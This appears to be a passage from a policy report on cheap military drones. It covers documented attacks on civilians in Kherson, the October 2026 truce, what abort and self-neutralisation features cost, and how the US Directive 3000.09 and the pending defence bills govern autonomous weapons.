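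*They are hunting us* (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, 2025) concentrates on Kherson. The commission interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to specific places. For a later report to the UN General Assembly, the commission (2025) interviewed 226 people and examined over 500 videos. It found similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river and its estuary. Human Rights Watch also studied Kherson and found that all the attacks it examined involved quadcopters, which are relatively inexpensive.

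| Source | Period | Area | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadly Drones* | February 2022 to April 2025 | Kherson region | 179 | 1,481 |
| Human Rights Watch | 1 May to 16 December 2024 | Kherson | at least 30 | 483 |
| Commission, May 2025 | June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | Two districts of Kherson region | 146 | 1,405 |
| Commission, October 2025 | July 2024 to October 2025 | Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions | over 200 | over 2,000 |

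These counts overlap, so adding them would count many victims more than once. The commission's figures come from Ukrainian officials, while the monitors verified their own.

Nearly all the drones involved sent live video to the pilot. The UN's findings, reported by UN News (2025), suggested that this did not help pilots distinguish civilians from soldiers, though in theory it should. The monitors documented at least 237 attacks that killed or injured civilians in cars and buses. In some of the videos, the pilot seemed to choose the first moving vehicle in sight. Drones also attacked ambulances and first responders at least 29 times.

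One victim, a 68-year-old man, was driving home with his wife after buying vegetables in October 2024 when he noticed a drone following the car. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The pilot dropped a shell on him, injuring him. Neither danger to the pilot nor a lack of information plausibly explains that decision.

The commission found that some pilots sometimes waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before releasing an explosive, which probably made the blast more deadly. Time to observe a target can help someone avoid a mistake, as Arkin hoped, but it can also make a deliberate attack more effective.

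The videos cannot establish how often pilots spared civilians, because the people running the Telegram channels linked to the Russian units chose which ones to publish and had no reason to show pilots holding fire. Kherson's governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks in 30 days in the summer of 2024, with 119 people killed or injured, or about one for every 28 attacks. The count does not show how many of the other attacks were aimed at soldiers, missed or hit empty buildings. Neither UN body could fully investigate drone attacks in Russian-held areas, partly because they had no access.

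### Orders, intent and price

Deliberate policy explains these attacks better than the low cost of the drones, which the restraint claim would treat as a partial cause. The commission concluded that Russian forces had intentionally attacked civilians as part of an organised policy, and had committed murder as a crime against humanity. The Telegram channels had declared parts of Kherson a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a legitimate target. The commission knew of no attempt by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks.

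In the model, a force with such a policy gives no weight to harming civilians, or even counts it as a gain. A better camera would then only help its pilots find more people to attack.

The types of drone used are also evidence against the idea that pilots were careless because they expected to lose their aircraft. In its first report, the commission found that most of the drones dropped explosives and could fly home for another mission. One-way drones became more common during 2025, but the attacks were already frequent and systematic by then.

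Russian commanders also appear to have cared about losing drones. In July 2025 Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, who commanded the forces responsible for the area, briefed the Russian defence minister on a new drone control system. According to the commission's October report, the system was meant to coordinate the drones under "a unified plan", reduce losses and track their use. An army can therefore try to preserve its drones while using them to attack civilians, which weakens the assumption that people who value an aircraft will be careful about what it hits.

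Some evidence suggests carelessness. About two-thirds of the civilians whom short-range drones killed or injured were men, compared with 50% to 55% for other weapons in the Kherson region. *Deadly Drones* suggests that pilots may have assumed, without checking, that men were soldiers. It also says that some of the attacks may have been deliberate, a more cautious view of intent than the commission's. Pilots who could easily get another drone might well have been less inclined to check. But nobody has compared them with pilots of expensive drones under the same orders, so it is hard to separate the effect of price from that of training or hostility.

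The drones' low price probably affected the number of attacks more than the choice of victims. The monitors attribute the spread of short-range drones on both sides to low production costs and accuracy. These drones caused very few civilian casualties in 2022, but the monthly number doubled in July 2024 and continued to rise. An army that had only jets costing $10 million each could not have attacked a single region 3,300 times in a month.

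### The truce of October 2026

A truce in Kherson is a rare case in which the orders changed while the drones stayed the same. Meduza's *Ceasefire takes effect in Russian-occupied Oleshky amid humanitarian catastrophe* (2026) reports that both armies stopped firing early on 27 October so that aid could reach a Russian-held town across the river and civilians could leave. According to The Straits Times' *Longest truce of Ukraine war ends in Kherson* (2026), the truce lasted until 1 November, and neither side reported a violation after it began.

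The drones stopped coming during the truce, and two days in, *Russia's longest ceasefire or Putin's PR stunt?* (Lastovyria and Khelemendyk, 2026) described people in Kherson using the quiet to walk the streets. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region during the truce. It counted 111 civilian casualties there from all weapons in October as a whole, or roughly four a day outside the truce.

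Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026) reported new attacks on 2 November. By 5 November, the attacks had killed one person and injured 13, according to local officials quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

Quadcopters presumably cost the same during those ten days as before, so the truce is good evidence that commanders can restrain even very cheap drones when they want to. It is weaker evidence about pilots' decisions in the air, because the order stopped the attacks altogether rather than requiring pilots to distinguish between targets. Both sides also had unusually strong reasons to comply for a few days under international attention.

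### The cost of being able to stop

An operator who is willing to hold fire also needs equipment that makes it possible. An abort link carries the order to stop. Identification equipment, such as a good camera and recognition software, helps the operator see whether there is a reason to stop. Self-neutralisation makes the explosive harmless if the drone finds no target or crashes.

Some of this hardware costs about the same on any drone, so it makes up a larger share of a cheap drone's price. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra parts cost $2,000 per drone. The last column shows how many drones a force could buy with a budget that would have bought 10,000 without those parts.

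| Price of drone | Increase in price | Drones for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| $750, a very small quadcopter | 267% | 2,727 |
| $35,000, a LUCAS one-way drone | 6% | 9,459 |
| $10 million, an uncrewed jet | 0.02% | 9,998 |

An official buying jets would hardly notice the expense, but one buying small quadcopters could afford almost three-quarters fewer of them. The extra parts also add weight and use power, which matters more on a small aircraft. The buyer expects to lose the drones, so the parts will seldom last many missions. A $2,000 camera costs $20 a flight if the drone flies 100 times, but $2,000 if it flies once.

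Software is different because copying it costs almost nothing. If recognition software costs $20 million to develop, it adds $2,000 to the price of each of 10,000 drones but only $20 to each of a million. The US paper describes a remotely operated gun mount that users can program with no-fire zones, and adding similar zones to a drone that already tracks its position should be fairly cheap. Building more drones can therefore make some hold-fire checks more affordable.

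Many small drones also have the basic equipment for breaking off an attack, since their pilots need a camera and a radio link to steer. The expense is an obstacle mainly for drones that fly without a pilot, because their designers have to add a link, a camera or both. A longer-range or jam-resistant link would cost even more.

Self-neutralisation need not be expensive either. The US paper points out that anti-aircraft shells often destroy themselves after a set time, so that those that miss do not explode among people on the ground. If armies can afford this for a single shell, they can probably afford some version of it for most drones. The paper recommends wider use of such mechanisms, but does not say what they cost or how reliable they would be on a drone shot down in flight.

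### Evidence that cheap drones lack these features

Some cheap drones have no way to identify their target. *Deadly Drones* mentions short-range, one-way drones that follow a programmed satellite-navigation route and have no camera. Their operators cannot see whether a bus has stopped at the chosen spot. *Deadly Drones* adds that most short-range drones in use do have live cameras. Price may not be the only reason to leave out the camera, since a drone that sends no video has no video link for an enemy to jam.

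The evidence on self-neutralisation is thinner. The commission's October report describes a drone that hit a house in the Mykolaiv region without exploding, and another that landed unexploded on an electrical transformer. The head of a fire brigade was inspecting the second drone when more drones attacked and injured him. These cases show that drones can leave explosives behind, but not whether the drones lacked a safety mechanism or had one that failed.

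Planned losses make this problem larger. The twelve-drone mission loses six drones on average. If all twelve were armed and none of the lost drones exploded or disarmed itself, each mission would leave an average of six live warheads on the ground. The people living nearby would have to find and remove them, even if the commander had already accepted the loss of the drones.

The truce also showed why an abort link cannot replace self-neutralisation, since an order to stop that reaches a pilot within seconds cannot disarm a mine that has no receiver. While the pilots held their fire, the UN monitors continued to record civilian casualties from mines in the Kherson region, where local officials had earlier told the commission that drones were dropping mines on roads and in villages.

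## Rules that require human judgment

The October truce in Kherson showed that commanders can stop even very cheap drones by ordering their pilots to hold fire. But it lasted only a few days, and both governments wanted it. A standing rule could make people take care every day, however little a drone costs. The main American one is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

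### What the directive requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version on 25 January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. Garamone (2023) reports in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the revision left the core of the policy unchanged.

That core is a requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Several more specific rules support it:

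- The armed services must test hardware and software realistically, including against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
- Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.
- Designers must make failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

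The limits of time and area matter most for holding fire. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers along ten kilometres of road for half an hour. If it finds none in that time, it must stop, so it should not be attacking vehicles in the next town an hour later. But if a fuel lorry is on that road during that half hour, the limits would not prevent the drone from mistaking it for a launcher.

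The rules about controls help with supervision because they give officials grounds to reject a screen that hides which drone has a fault. But they do not limit the number of drones per operator.

The directive places its weakest limits on the decision to launch. People who authorise an attack must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. A commander must therefore refuse an unlawful mission, but a lawful mission can still be rash, and the directive does little to replace the hesitation commanders feel when they risk a pilot or an expensive aircraft.

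### Judgment before launch

The directive does not require a human to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. It quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

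The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It permits such weapons, subject to review. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgment before launch, by studying the area, choosing a time when civilians are unlikely to be there and setting the limits.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive's text does not require this, though the statement may accurately describe practice. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there were no known reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon had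 not directly denied it.

The rules on stopping an attack are also loose. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must let a person intervene before it does unacceptable damage, but the definition of autonomous weapons also includes some without this feature. The Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither provision requires a communications link that works through jamming. A "fail-deadly" drone, Scharre's term for one that keeps choosing targets after losing contact, could probably comply if it stayed within its limits and senior officials approved it.

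Requiring approval for every strike would close this gap, but approval can also fail as a safeguard. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when artificial intelligence leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval also adds little protection when the person giving it relies on the same faulty data used to choose the target. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military site.

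### Semi-autonomous by intention

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The word "intended" makes the category depend on both what a weapon can do and how a force plans to use it.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can step in, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision to attack. So although the drones might be able to complete an attack alone, their settings and operating procedures reportedly make them semi-autonomous in use.

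The directive includes some safeguards. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, and a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs that review. Commanders need approval to use or modify a weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover. Even so, a drone that already has the necessary sensors and software may need little more than a new setting to become an autonomous weapon. A force could change that setting on thousands of drones at once, and would be tempted to do so if jamming cut their links during a battle.

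The directive's definition of a target group is stricter than some of the debate suggests. It excludes general classes of target, and even a particular model of tank, although Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow a group must be. Fifty drones ordered to attack any missile launcher they find would therefore be autonomous weapons, even though a human chose the type of target.

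Just Security also describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. A human selected the formation, but software would have to decide which tanks had belonged to it. Such cases could be common with cheap drones, because many are slow enough to give their targets time to move.

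### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Among other things, they check the risks to people and objects that are not targets.

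Many drones never reach these officials:

| Drone | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout | No | No |
| One-way attack drone that a pilot steers until impact | Probably not, since it exempts manually guided munitions | No |
| Attack drone that homes in on a target its operator chose | Yes | No |
| Supervised drone that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
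| Attack drone that finds its own targets of a general type | Yes | Yes |

Most of the small attack drones now flying in Ukraine would fall into the second or third row if the United States used them. Exempting drones that a pilot steers all the way is reasonable in a policy about autonomy, because a person makes the decisions. The exemption for unarmed scouts is riskier when drones share information. If a scout mislabels a bus as a missile launcher and passes the label to an armed drone, the directive covers only the armed drone, although people testing the armed drone might still discover the problem.

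The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and human judgment. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress would therefore learn of a waiver after the decision, possibly when the drones were already in use. The Pentagon must also report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

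These duties make the American policy firmer than its nearest international counterpart, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department issued the declaration in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. American commanders have to obey the directive, whereas the declaration is a political commitment without the force of a treaty. About 30 countries want to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States does not support a ban.

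### Cheap drones under the same rules

The directive does not distinguish by price or number. On paper, a $750 quadcopter that chooses its own targets needs the same approvals as a $10 million jet that does so.

It comes closest to mentioning attritable weapons in a clause on testing. The services must test a weapon properly even if it lacks a "survivability Key Performance Parameter", a formal requirement that it survive enemy action. A drone that a force plans to lose may well have no such requirement, but officials still cannot skip the tests on the grounds that it is disposable. This partly answers the restraint claim, which assumes that no other check makes up for the low cost of a loss.

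Ignoring numbers is more of a problem, because senior officials approve a type of weapon, not a quantity. Their approval remains valid unless the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Using a larger force or more drones per operator doesn't by itself require a new approval. Officials might approve a drone after seeing ten operators direct fifty of them, and a commander might later send five thousand with a hundred operators.

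They could prevent this by writing a maximum into the drone's doctrine, since commanders must use weapons in line with their doctrine and testing. They must also confirm, before forces receive the drone, that its controls and training allow appropriate judgment. But the directive does not require them to set a maximum or to reassess when the force grows.

The size of a force also affects how much risk is acceptable. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but does not specify whether that means the risk from each drone or from the whole force. If one flight in 1,000 ends in an unintended attack, a force that makes 100 flights a year should expect one such attack a decade, while a force that makes 100,000 should expect 100 a year. Officials could add up the risk across all drones of the same type, as Scharre proposed, but they could also approve both forces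 on the same test results.

### Testing software that every drone shares

Testing is the directive's main protection against shared faults. The services must look for unexpected behaviour before a weapon enters use, and check after software changes that critical safety features still work. They must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. If an army changed its uniforms, for example, new tests might show that recognition software had become less accurate.

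To be 95% confident that a drone makes fewer than one wrongful attack per 1,000 flights, testers would need about 3,000 independent flights with none (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If every flight used up a $35,000 LUCAS drone, the test would cost $105 million. That would add 30% to the price of each drone in a force of 10,000, but only 3% in a force of 100,000. Thorough testing therefore becomes more important and costs less per drone as the force grows.

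No service could repeat 3,000 real flights for software that changes every few days. The directive encourages automated tools such as simulation, which could run that many trials quickly. But a simulation reveals a fault only if it includes the trigger, and the F-22's designers had not foreseen what crossing the date line would do.

The directive also does little to limit how far a fault can spread. It does not require a force to run different software on different drones or to release updates in stages, so the force could install a tested but faulty program on every drone on the same day.

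### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

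The instruction to update the directive mentions the chain of command but not human judgment. This omission could be significant, because a commander can be fully accountable for drones that nobody is watching. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". This is closer to supervision, but it does not require anyone to be monitoring at the time of a strike.

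Parts of the memorandum could reduce shared faults. It aims to prevent companies from materially modifying a military system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should stop a supplier from sending a bad update to every drone unannounced. It also favours using several suppliers, which could reduce shared faults, but only if the drones in a force run different programs.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June with six questions about the update. He asked how it would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also feared that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, to make an ally close its bases or airspace to American forces. If that left spare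 drones out of range, they would be little help.

By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive. It may have finished one without announcing it, since the law requires it to notify only congressional committees. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one.

### Slow review and hurried testing

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay is dangerous too. When Hegseth issued separate orders on defences against drones in October, a spokesperson said the responsible task force would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat moved fast (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy out of date within six months, and that the United States has to respond to what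 its adversaries introduce.

The case for speed is most persuasive when the new software corrects a fault. Suppose a fault in drones already in use causes one wrongful attack a day, and testing the correction takes five days. Waiting allows five wrongful attacks. Releasing the correction immediately causes just as many on average if there is a 5% chance that it contains a new fault that testing would have caught and that leads to 100 wrongful attacks. If the chance is lower, releasing it immediately is safer. Commanders could also ground the drones until the tests are finished, which avoids both risks but leaves them without the drones for five days.

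Critics fear that a new directive would shorten the tests. Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that might attack their own troops, but less reason to reject one that sometimes crashes if they already expect to lose half their drones. Yet the fault that causes the crashes might also cause wrongful attacks.

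It is hard to tell how much delay the senior review causes. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, or to which weapons. The complaint about delay seems weak for most attritable drones in current use, because they do not need senior review. In an emergency, the deputy secretary can waive the review for the rest. Retesting probably causes more delay for attritable drones, but it is also the best protection against a shared fault.

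### The defence bills for 2027

Congress has been considering writing some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its version of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would put the existing review process into law and add more detailed requirements, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

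| Subject | Directive of January 2023 | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Understandable controls and feedback on the system's status | Supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data |
| Holding fire | The weapon breaks off or gets operator input if it cannot stay within its limits | A way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
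| Targeting records | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target |
| Shared faults | Testing, retesting and monitoring | Testing standards in law, and a repository of failures and near misses |

The provision on holding fire would make the biggest difference, since the directive allows some autonomous weapons that an operator cannot override. It would be most expensive to apply to cheap drones that currently fly without a link. A radio command would still fail under heavy jamming, so the provision's effect would depend largely on whether the Pentagon accepted an automatic shut-off as a way to terminate an attack.

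The repository could help engineers notice a shared fault that routine losses would otherwise hide, but only if units carefully reported even the losses they had planned for. The Pentagon's testing office would also have to make sure the weapons worked as expected, but the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks. This proposal is the most relevant to launching, because such software could influence whether commanders send drones and how many. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls it a "big change". He points out that planning an operation usually involves many specialists who check one another's work, while it is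 almost impossible to see how artificial intelligence reached its answer. In the same article, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improves.

Both bills then ran into a dispute over the war with Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Neither appears to have become law by early December. Until one does, the defence secretary can loosen or tighten the directive without a vote in Congress, provided he notifies the defence committees within 30 days. In the memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon was still planning a fallback in case Congress did not pass legislation for the new Autonomous Warfare Command.
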